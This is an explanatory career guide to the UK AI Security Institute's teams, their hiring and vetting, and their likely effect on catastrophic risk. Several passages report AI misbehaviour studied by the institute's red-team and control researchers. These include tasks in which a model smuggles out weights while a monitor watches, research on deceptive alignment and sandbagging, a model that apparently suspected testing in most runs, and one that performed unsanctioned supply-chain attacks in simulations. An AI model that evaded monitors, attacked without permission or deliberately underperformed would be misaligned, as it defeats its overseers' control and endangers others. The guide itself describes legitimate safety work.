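# Choosing a team at the UK AI Security Institute

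## What the institute does and which teams it has

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI systems, study how those systems could do serious harm and look for ways to prevent it. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Their work includes pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it.

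AISI is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its early access depends on the developers' goodwill. *Our Research Agenda* (AI Security Institute, 2025) lists three ways the institute's research is meant to have an effect. The institute briefs officials in Britain and allied governments on what the newest models can do, turns its findings into standards and protocols, and works with developers as an outside technical partner, telling them about weaknesses it has found.

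### History, leadership and money

The institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament that month, the technology secretary Peter Kyle stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. The institute continued to work on loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. The 2025 agenda, published under the new name, gives the subject several long sections.

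Until 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's functions among other departments, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put AISI under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. In late November the AI Security Institute's *Careers* still placed it within DSIT, so applicants may see the same institute described as part of either department.

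Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now lead AISI as Directors, the title they used in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. In mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, Adam Beaumont was Interim Director, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was Chair and Geoffrey Irving was Chief Scientist. By late November, AISI described Irving as its former Chief Scientist. Jade Leung stepped down as Chief Technology Officer at the end of September and became Vice-Chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). With so much turnover in leadership in under six months, a team's plans from before the autumn may have changed.

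In mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66m a year to spend, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5bn. Its money comes from the government's spending settlements. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share of the 2025 settlement at £240m, enough for a little over three and a half years at £66m a year. The Treasury added to this on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million" for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, but gives no period. The period matters a lot for estimating how much AISI will hire, because the sum would nearly double the annual budget over two years but add a bit less than half over four. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the Budget on 28 October included more than £700m for AI safety and British technology firms.

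### The teams and their subjects

Each team at AISI has its own subject, lead and job adverts. Older documents also use the word "workstream" for a team. Six teams appear in the 2026 adverts: Chem Bio, CAST, the Red Team, Model Transparency, Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations, and Societal Impacts.

Chem Bio works on chemical and biological misuse. A model good enough at science to help a legitimate laboratory might also help someone make a weapon, and AISI wants to know how much each new model could help with this. It publishes little about its methods and deliberately left the details of this work out of the 2025 agenda. The Treasury's October package also includes £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab is a new institution with its own funding, separate from the Chem Bio team.

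The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST) does cyber work on how a model could help an attacker, for instance by finding flaws in software or writing malicious tools. By 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of such skills. Because automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, AISI also used what it calls expert probing, in which specialists in cyber security and AI look for that limit by working with the model by hand. Its plans at that time included cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where researchers test how well a person or a model can attack.

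The autonomy half concerns what a model could do without a human directing it. One set of 50 tasks measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model must smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, while it does a legitimate job and a second model watches for anything suspicious. AISI probably put autonomy and cyber security in one team because they overlap. A model that steals weights from its developer's servers is carrying out a cyber attack, and in 2025 the autonomy researchers already planned to build tests of this kind with their cyber colleagues.

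The Red Team looks for failures in models and in the protections around them. It has three sub-teams, which AISI describes in its *Expression of Interest* for the team.

The Misuse sub-team attacks safeguards, which are measures such as trained refusals and monitoring that stop people from using a model to do harm. Its members look for new kinds of attack and build software that runs attacks automatically. They pass the results to governments and to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

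The Alignment sub-team looks for misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Its researchers test whether models behave well because that serves some other aim (deceptive alignment), sabotage research, or try to copy themselves out of their developer's systems. They also try to find the underlying causes of bad behaviour. One candidate is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can all give a system reason to seek the same things, such as resources or its own survival.

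The Control sub-team assumes that a model may be misaligned anyway. Developers can restrict such a model or have another model monitor it, and these measures need to work even if the model tries to get past them. The sub-team works with leading companies to test this, and it writes algorithms that search for ways the measures could fail.

Model Transparency, judging by its name, studies a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Researchers call methods that use a model's internal workings "white-box", and methods that use only its inputs and outputs "black-box". In 2025 AISI's autonomy researchers were investigating one white-box technique, the linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They hoped it would help against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This is probably the part of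 the older agenda closest to the newer team's subject.

The Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations team has the least obvious origins of the institute's teams. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and risk modelling means working out how it could cause harm. AISI took some of its risk modelling methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, for example, an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A reasonable guess is that this team uses the same methods.

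The last of the six, Societal Impacts, appears to cover how AI affects people and institutions. Two areas of the 2025 agenda fit here. In the first, researchers planned to track how businesses and individuals adopt AI and where this creates large-scale risks, such as overreliance, labour market disruption or instability when many agents trade with one another. In the second, they ran experiments with human participants on whether AI systems can persuade or deceive people, and on the one-sided emotional bonds that users form with these systems.

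### Old names and new ones

Much of what an applicant will read about AISI dates from 2025 and uses older names. The 2025 agenda lists six risk areas (cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence) and separate groups for safeguards, control, alignment and testing methods. The table gives the nearest current match for each. All the matches are inferred from wording, and some are much more certain than others.

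| Name in the 2025 agenda | Nearest name in the 2026 adverts | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Misuse, Autonomous Systems | CAST | The team's full name combines the two |
| Dual-use Science | Chem Bio | The agenda also calls this area "chemical-biological risks" |
| Safeguard Analysis | Red Team: Misuse | Very similar accounts of the attack work |
| Control | Red Team: Control | Same name, with more stress on testing companies' own measures |
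| Alignment | No clear match | The Red Team's Alignment sub-team does different work |
| Societal Resilience, Human Influence | Societal Impacts | Breadth of the new name only |
| Criminal Misuse | No clear match | Possibly part of Red Team: Misuse |
| Science of Evaluations, Capabilities Post-Training | No clear match | No similar name |

The Misuse sub-team very probably took over the attacking side of Safeguard Analysis. In 2025 Safeguard Analysis was breaking developers' safeguards both by hand and with automated attacks, which is the Misuse sub-team's job today. On the defensive side, its researchers wanted better ways to remove a single dangerous skill from a model and to limit the misuse of open-weight models, which anybody can download and alter. AISI mentions neither project in its description of the Red Team, so somebody who mainly wants to build defences should ask which team does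 that work now.

"Alignment" is the name most likely to mislead, because two groups doing different work have used it. The 2025 Alignment group did mathematical theory, backed by experiments. It sought what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a training process has converged, some claim about the resulting system must hold, for instance that it is honest. Part of the programme built on debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge questions too hard to judge directly. The Red Team's Alignment sub-team tests existing models for bad behaviour, which is closer to what the Autonomous Systems researchers were planning in 2025 than to the 2025 Alignment group's theory.

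It is unclear what became of the theorists after Irving left the post of Chief Scientist. None of the six team names in the 2026 adverts plainly covers their programme, but this is only weak evidence that the group has gone. AISI may have kept it without hiring for it, or may now support such work mainly through grants to outside researchers, for which it had more than £15m in mid-2026. The Alignment sub-team may therefore not be the place for an applicant who wants to prove theorems about debate.

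The evidence that Societal Impacts replaced both Societal Resilience and Human Influence is weaker, because the AI Security Institute still listed those two as separate research areas in mid-2026. They could be two subjects within one team, the merger could have come later, or the new team could have taken over only some of their work.

### How openings appear

AISI's teams advertise posts as they arise rather than in a yearly round, so an applicant in any given month may have two teams to choose from, or one, or none. On 23 November 2026, AISI's careers page listed no technical roles. The only vacancy was for a workplace technology engineer to look after the institute's own systems. A team missing from the adverts has not necessarily closed. Science of Evaluations, which checks how far AISI's measurements can be trusted, and Capabilities Post-Training, which tries to get the best possible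 performance from a model under test, may both still exist but not be hiring.

When no suitable post is open, a person can sometimes leave their details with a particular team by sending an expression of interest. The Red Team accepts these from research engineers and scientists of any seniority who cannot find a listed role that matches their skills. They submit a CV and a cover letter, and AISI's recruiters contact them if a suitable role comes up. An expression of interest is not an application for a specific job and does not commit AISI to anything, so anyone who sends one should still watch for adverts.

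### What to compare

Three questions matter most in choosing between the teams. The first is whether the applicant could get the job and do it well, given the skills the team wants and any security clearance the post requires, such as Security Check (SC) or the stricter Developed Vetting (DV). The second is how much the team's work could reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The third is how a few years there would affect the applicant's later career.

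Personal fit, which belongs to the first question, means how well a person would do a job compared with the others who could do it. A good programmer may therefore have poor fit for a team whose other candidates are all excellent programmers, but strong fit for one where few of them can program. Career capital, which belongs to the third question, means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that help a person in later jobs.

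Counterfactual impact, which bears on the second question, is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that Anna would do work worth 10 units in a post at AISI, and that Ben, the next candidate, would do work worth 9. Elsewhere, Anna would do work worth 4 and Ben would do work worth 3. The total is 13 whether Anna takes the post (10 plus 3) or Ben does (9 plus 4), so Anna's decision does not change the total, however important the post is. If the post would otherwise stay empty, her taking it would add 6. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows why an applicant should ask how hard a team finds it to fill its posts as well as how much its work matters.

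## Who each team hires

### Scientists and engineers

AISI hires two kinds of technical researcher. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems that run those experiments, and keep them fast and reliable. AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, divides the Misuse sub-team's work this way. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for Model Transparency, which closed in June, uses nearly the same division. Neither team separates the roles strictly, since Misuse staff can alternate between them and Model Transparency only wants to know which one an applicant leans towards.

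Applicants for scientist roles usually need published research, while applicants for engineering roles can point to working software. Someone who writes excellent code but has never chosen a research question should probably apply as an engineer, even to a team whose subject they know well.

### The work and the skills

Chem Bio has the widest mix of people, including virologists, machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy specialists. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* invites people with a background in machine learning, biology, chemistry or biosecurity, and engineers who build scientific software. Team members test what models can do, work out realistic routes to harm and look for weak points in safeguards. One strong background is probably enough, since few people have several.

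The team's biological-models post is much narrower. It covers specialised models, such as those that design proteins or predict their structure, and the scientist checks whether good results on a computer would hold up in a laboratory. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* requires hands-on work with such models, practical machine learning skills, and enough biology to judge whether a result makes sense. Specialist knowledge of a field such as virology is welcome but optional. A virologist who has never worked with these models might therefore suit the team but not this post.

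CAST looks for cyber security experts and software engineers of any seniority. Its staff build cyber ranges and run pre-deployment tests, including one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They also investigate odd results, such as a model cheating in a test, and answer urgent questions about what open-weight models can do. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team* lists no required skills and doesn't mention publications, so CAST may be the easiest team to join for an experienced engineer without a research record. Pre-deployment tests have to fit around developers' release dates, so some of the work probably comes in rushes.

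Publications matter most in the Misuse sub-team, which looks for hands-on research with language models, papers at leading machine learning conferences or journals, and clean research code. It also welcomes experience in security or red-teaming. Researchers test safeguards and might also build a benchmark for monitoring systems that look for signs of misuse across several conversations. AISI describes its criteria as examples of useful experience and hires from junior to principal level, so a junior engineer without papers still has a chance.

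The Alignment sub-team puts more weight on engineering. A February summary of the AI Security Institute's *Alignment Red Team Research Engineer/Scientist* lists software engineering, machine learning and Python as the main requirements, ideally with some AI research projects. *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes the work in more detail. It is published by MATS, a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors. Two AISI researchers mentor this group, and their past project ideas include measuring how often models overstate what they achieved on long tasks, and writing software that searches for misbehaviour automatically. The Red Team's sub-teams share tools and findings, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, so the Control sub-team probably looks for similar skills.

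The Model Transparency team studies why models are becoming harder to check. A model may detect that it is being tested, for example, or write out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Its researchers run experiments on open-weight models and use white-box methods to look for misalignment that behavioural tests miss. They also review developers' safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

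The team accepts blog posts and other public work as evidence of ability, which helps people from outside universities. Both scientists and engineers must be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work. Scientists also need experience in language-model research, and the judgement to drop a bad idea early and find flaws in safety claims. Engineers must be able to write production-quality Python and have experience working with language models at scale. Experience studying models' internal workings is useful for either role but not essential.

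The Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations team probably does the least programming. A researcher might take one scenario, such as a model deceiving its developer while it works inside the company, and set out what would have to happen at each step and how plausible each step is. The researcher then specifies tests for AISI's other teams to run, and works out which routes to harm would remain after a given countermeasure. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an advert from early 2026, calls for experience of structured threat or risk analysis (in AI or another field), clear writing, and deep knowledge of either cyber security or AI alignment. A safety analyst from the nuclear industry could offer the analysis experience and clear writing, but would have to learn cyber security or alignment.

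Geoffrey Irving was advising both this team and Model Transparency when they advertised jobs. He has since left the post of Chief Scientist, so applicants to either team should ask who now helps set its direction.

Societal Impacts advertised for engineers in June. Applicants must write good Python, know enough machine learning to follow recent papers, and have experience in at least one of data engineering, machine learning engineering or web development. The AI Security Institute's advert, *Research Engineer*, lists training in social science, economics or criminology as desirable. One sample project is a study in which several people and AI systems talk and play a game together, and another is to collect and analyse public examples of AI agents. The team also studies how AI helps criminals, so it may have taken over some of the criminal misuse work in the 2025 agenda.

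### Nationality, residence and vetting

Nationality or immigration status can limit an applicant's choice of team, whatever their skills. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. For non-technical roles, applicants must meet the civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. An American who doesn't meet those rules could therefore be eligible for an engineering role but not a policy role.

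All staff must pass a basic check of their identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. For most technical posts, AISI also strongly prefers people who could get a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), a lighter clearance than SC. The risk modelling team prefers people eligible for SC and may also require DV. Chem Bio makes DV a condition of employment, though AISI will sponsor people who do not already hold it.

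It is harder to say how long a person must have lived in the UK, because AISI has published several different figures.

| AISI page | Residence for SC | Residence for DV |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling advert, closed March 2026 | About 2 years | About 5 years |
| Biological-models advert, closed September 2026 | 5 years | About 10 years |
| Chem Bio expression of interest | Not stated | 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row |
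| Careers page, November 2026 | Usually 2 years or more | Usually 10 years or more |

Two of the conflicting DV figures come from the same team, Chem Bio, and official guidance doesn't settle which is right. *National security vetting*, the government's description of the clearance levels, sets no minimum period of residence. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of 3 to 10 years, depending on the level, and adds that a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar". The rule exists to give vetting staff enough records to check. Someone with six years in the UK should therefore ask AISI before giving up on Chem Bio, while someone who arrived last year should probably look at other teams.

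UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting service, carries out the checks. For SC, it checks criminal, credit and Security Service (MI5) records, and interviews the applicant only if something needs clearing up. For DV, it also reviews the applicant's finances in full, questions referees and interviews the applicant, usually for about three hours. *DV*, UKSV's guide for applicants, warns that the topics can include family, health, drug use and sexual history. There is no fixed list of reasons for refusal, but lying or hiding something can itself be a reason.

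UKSV does not give applicants a decision date. In 2023, it aimed to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that it had missed both targets since 2021. Performance has since improved. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) reported that the service was meeting all its targets. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, gave a similar assurance in April but declined to release detailed waiting times.

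If the targets are still the same, most DV cases finish within 95 days, but 15% could take longer without UKSV missing its target. *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, puts the longer DV cases at over six months. Applicants for DV posts should plan for a wait that long.

Applicants cannot start security vetting on their own, because an employer has to sponsor the application. UKSV's general guidance, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, advises people not to leave their current job until the sponsor has confirmed both the clearance and a start date. A person who fails vetting after a provisional offer loses the post and may never learn why.

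The screening call is a good time to raise all this, before the applicant spends a weekend on a take-home test. The applicant should ask which clearance the post needs, how AISI counts residence in a case like theirs, and whether they could start work while DV is still in progress. Cabinet Office policy in 2018 allowed conditional appointments, subject to a risk assessment, but an individual team may not offer them. If DV is only a possibility for the post, the applicant could also ask what would happen to the job if UKSV refused it later.

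Model Transparency, the risk modelling team and the biological-models post require about three days a week in person, and the last two specify London.

### The hiring process

Applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with senior leadership. Model Transparency's process includes a research interview and another about how the applicant works with others. For the biological-models post, applicants did a take-home exercise after the screening call and discussed their answers with an AISI expert. Non-technical applicants have a similar number of interviews, and some also give a presentation or do a take-home task.

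Recruiters may use AI tools to summarise applications and help rank them against the published criteria, but people make the decisions. Applicants should therefore show clearly how their experience matches each criterion. They may also use AI, but AISI can withdraw their application if they invent experience or pass off AI-generated ideas as their own.

The early stages take little time, and a rejection after the first call is a much smaller setback than a year in the wrong job. Model Transparency tells people who are unsure whether they meet its criteria to apply anyway. This seems like good advice for the other teams too, provided the applicant meets any firm clearance requirement.

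### Testing fit before applying

Someone can test in a weekend whether they might like evaluation work by building a small evaluation in Inspect, AISI's open-source tool for testing models. A basic evaluation needs a set of tasks, some code that gives them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. They could write 50 harmless questions in a subject they know, run two models on them and read every answer that was marked wrong. Some of those answers will probably turn out to be right, and whether they enjoy finding out why is a sign of whether the work would suit them. The Misuse sub-team and Model Transparency both list Inspect as relevant experience, so the exercise also helps with an application.

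This is a poor test for some teams. For risk modelling, a better test is to write a few pages on how one kind of accident could happen and ask a critical reader to find the gaps. Somebody considering CAST could spend a few evenings on public capture-the-flag exercises, which are legal practice puzzles in computer security. Somebody considering Societal Impacts could design a small study of how people use a chatbot and try it on a few willing friends.

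A person learns more from a mentored project, but it takes much longer. In the MATS stream, participants choose from a set of projects, have one to two hours of individual meetings a week and get more freedom over time. The mentors want people who already have some experience with language models, so the stream is a second step for most beginners. Model Transparency counts MATS or similar training in a scientist's favour.

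A half-hour talk with a team member can correct a false picture of the job. Asking "What did you do last week?" is more useful than asking about the team's mission, because the answer shows how much time goes into experiments, meetings, reports and fixing broken code. It also helps to ask why people have left the team.

### How much weight to give fit

It makes sense to join the team where one's fit is best, but people often judge their fit badly before they have tried the work. They know the subject from papers and talks, which leave out most of the daily routine. Personal fit also depends on the other candidates, whom an applicant never sees. AISI uses work tests and several interviews before it decides, rather than relying on what applicants write about themselves.

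For many people the differences in fit between teams will also be small. A good machine learning engineer could plausibly work for the Alignment sub-team, Model Transparency or Societal Impacts. A first choice need not be final. Robert Kirk, whom MATS lists as acting lead of the Alignment sub-team, previously worked on misuse. A slight preference based on reading adverts is therefore weak evidence of fit, and a large difference in how much the work matters should outweigh it. Clear evidence of poor fit should count for more. Someone who has tried security work twice and disliked it both times should not join CAST just because its subject is important.

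Trying things is more useful to people early in their careers, because they have longer to use what they learn. Suppose a three-month project has a one in five chance of leading someone to work they do 20% better. The expected gain is 4% of the work they have left to do. With 30 years left, that is more than a year of extra work, far more than the three months spent. With five years left, it is about two and a half months, slightly less than the project took. These numbers are invented, and a project may be useful in itself, but a recent graduate should usually be more willing to try an unfamiliar team than a specialist with 25 years of evidence about what they do well.

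## How much each team's work could reduce catastrophic risk

### The usual argument

People who want to reduce catastrophic risk often conclude that they should work on alignment. Applied to AISI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Loss of control is the largest catastrophic risk from AI.
2. Each team could remove about the same fraction of the risk it works on.
3. The applicant would add about as much to one team as to any other.
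4. So the applicant should join an alignment team.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. To see what happens when one of them is false, it helps to write the applicant's impact as a product:

impact = size of the risk × fraction the team could remove × share due to this person

The size of the risk is the probability of that kind of catastrophe over some period, such as the next 20 years. The fraction is the part of that probability the team's work could remove. The share is the part of the team's contribution that would disappear if the next-best candidate had the job instead. The argument works if the fraction and the share are the same for every team, because then only the size of the risk matters, but it can fail if they vary between teams more than the risks do.

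Even if the argument works, it applies to several teams. The Alignment and Control sub-teams, Model Transparency, and parts of CAST and of the risk modelling team all work on loss of control.

### Is loss of control the largest risk?

In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

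This is a good reason to take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show how the risk compares with others. An engineered pandemic could kill on the same scale without any model misbehaving. Geoffrey Irving notes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that people still disagree widely about how plausible loss of control is and how it would happen.

Cyber attacks are the most visible harm today. Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Most cyber attacks come nowhere near causing mass death, but an attack on power or water supplies might. Cyber skill also matters for loss of control, because a model would probably need it to escape from its developer's servers.

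The first premise is therefore plausible but uncertain. The other two are weaker.

### A biologist's choice

The table compares two hypothetical candidates, a biologist with years of laboratory experience and a machine learning engineer, who could each join either Chem Bio or an alignment team. All the numbers are invented.

| Person and team | Size of the risk | Fraction the team could remove | Share due to this person | Impact |
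|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist, Chem Bio | 2% | 0.5% | 3% | 3 in a million |
| Biologist, alignment | 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1 in a million |
| Engineer, Chem Bio | 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Engineer, alignment | 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 4 in a million |

In this example the alignment team removes twice as much risk as Chem Bio (200 in a million against 100 in a million). The engineer should choose alignment, but the biologist should choose Chem Bio because her share of the risk reduction there is six times as large. Few other candidates could do her job in Chem Bio, whereas an alignment team could easily find someone better at machine learning.

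Alignment becomes the better choice for the biologist if her share there is above 1.5%, half her share in Chem Bio. She might reach that if she has already done good research on language models. If her share stays at 0.5%, alignment is the better choice only if she puts the risk from loss of control above 30%.

All these numbers are uncertain, especially the fraction of risk a team could remove, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the alignment team could remove 2% of its risk rather than 0.2%, the biologist's impact there would be 10 in a million, and alignment would clearly be the better choice. A threefold difference between two teams is therefore weak evidence. The calculation is more useful for finding out which number the decision depends on. Here the biologist could ask Chem Bio how many suitable candidates it usually gets.

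The formula also leaves several things out:

- It ignores what both candidates would do otherwise, which made all the difference for Anna and Ben.
- It treats the risks as separate, so it undercounts work that helps with two of them, such as CAST's tests of whether a model could break into a developer's servers.
- It has no place for harm. A team could publish something that helps attackers, or give officials false confidence in a model.
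- It ignores timing. Work that pays off in ten years does nothing about a catastrophe in three.
- It counts only this job, and a post that teaches someone a lot may matter more for what they do next.

### How the work could reduce risk

AISI's research reduces risk only if somebody else acts on it. The three ways its agenda proposes to achieve this are informing governments, shaping international practice and advising developers.

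The November letter is the clearest example of the first. Burnham quoted it on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. The same day, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he had asked AISI to publish the letter, which briefed him on the growing risks.

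It is hard to say how much of this was due to AISI, because Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and officials suspected that AI had helped with a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Still, few research organisations can get four pages to a head of government and have him quote them a day later. A researcher would usually contribute to this indirectly, for example by producing a result that the directors cite.

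International practice changes more slowly. In July 2026 a network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed its first guidance on testing advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting in Seoul where members discussed it. AISI is also due to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Guidance like this matters only if developers follow it, and it is too early to know whether they will. A more concrete example is from 2024, when Irving, soon after joining AISI, helped get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

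The third way is the most direct, because a developer can fix a weakness before the public gets the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. The count doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were, or whether the developers would have found them anyway.

### Evidence from each area

**Cyber.** AISI's best recent evidence is a test on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route in for models to find, so a model had to discover its own.

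The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
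| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In April, the best result on AISI's ranges had been a model completing a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold but no login details would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their way through a well-built network, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside or avoid being caught. AISI plans to run separate tests that start from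 outside the network and from an existing foothold.

CAST's result gave governments and companies information they badly needed, and the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences. But the range took five months to build and failed to stop the first strong models tested on it. If models keep improving this fast, much of the team's effort will go into building harder tests, which probably makes one more good engineer more valuable.

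**Biology.** Because Chem Bio publishes so little, the best public evidence comes from other researchers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

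This suggests that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not replace practical laboratory skill, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers combined the results of individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial provides little evidence about people who already have some training.

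The result lowers the estimate of how much those older models added to the risk. Chem Bio's work is still just as useful, because somebody has to notice if the answer changes. Good scores on written biology questions are poor evidence of what a novice can do in a laboratory, so people who know laboratory work may be particularly valuable to the team.

**Alignment.** AISI supports alignment research partly through the Alignment Project, a grant programme launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one project, economists study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. In another, physicists try to make the results of training easier to predict.

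These figures show that many capable people want to work on alignment and that AISI can raise money for them, but not that any of the research will work. They also provide little information about the Red Team's Alignment sub-team. Someone who mainly wants to help choose and support outside projects should ask which posts involve the grants.

The Red Team's own work gives quicker results. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets without permission when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

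AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the test measured what the model would try rather than what it could do in public use. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of the runs in a later AISI evaluation. Model Transparency's work on models' internal activity could help if it can show what a model would do when it thinks nobody is checking.

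**Society.** *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments by AISI researchers and their colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far participants' views moved. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

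Scientifically, this is probably the most solid study of the four areas, because it measured real people's opinions in very large samples. Its link to catastrophe is weaker, because a change of view after one conversation might not last or affect how anybody votes, and even a badly distorted election is usually not a catastrophe in the sense used here.

### Why some teams can show results sooner

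The second premise, that each team could remove a similar fraction of the risk it works on, is probably the weakest. Irving describes a spectrum from risks already present to risks nobody has yet seen, and the work depends on where a risk falls on that spectrum.

Developers largely agree on what they are trying to prevent when it comes to the misuse of models for biological weapons, and they have put safeguards in place. AISI can therefore attack those safeguards and report the weaknesses it finds. A researcher may know within weeks whether an attack worked and whether the developer fixed the problem.

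Control is further along. When AISI began this research, no developer had protections of this kind to test, so one group of researchers had to build a simulated defence for another to try to beat. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that look for dangerous behaviour by their models, so researchers can now study real defences. Alignment is further still. Irving thinks no single approach to it is very likely to work, and favours trying several.

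The teams with the clearest results may not do the most good, because a result can be easy to measure when the problem is easy, and a developer might have solved an easy problem without AISI. Alignment research could have a small chance of a very large benefit, but few people would see that benefit in the first years. Applicants can therefore expect less feedback there, and any estimate of the fraction of risk the work could remove is less certain. Someone who needs regular signs of progress to work well may also contribute less to such a team.

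### Objections to working at AISI at all

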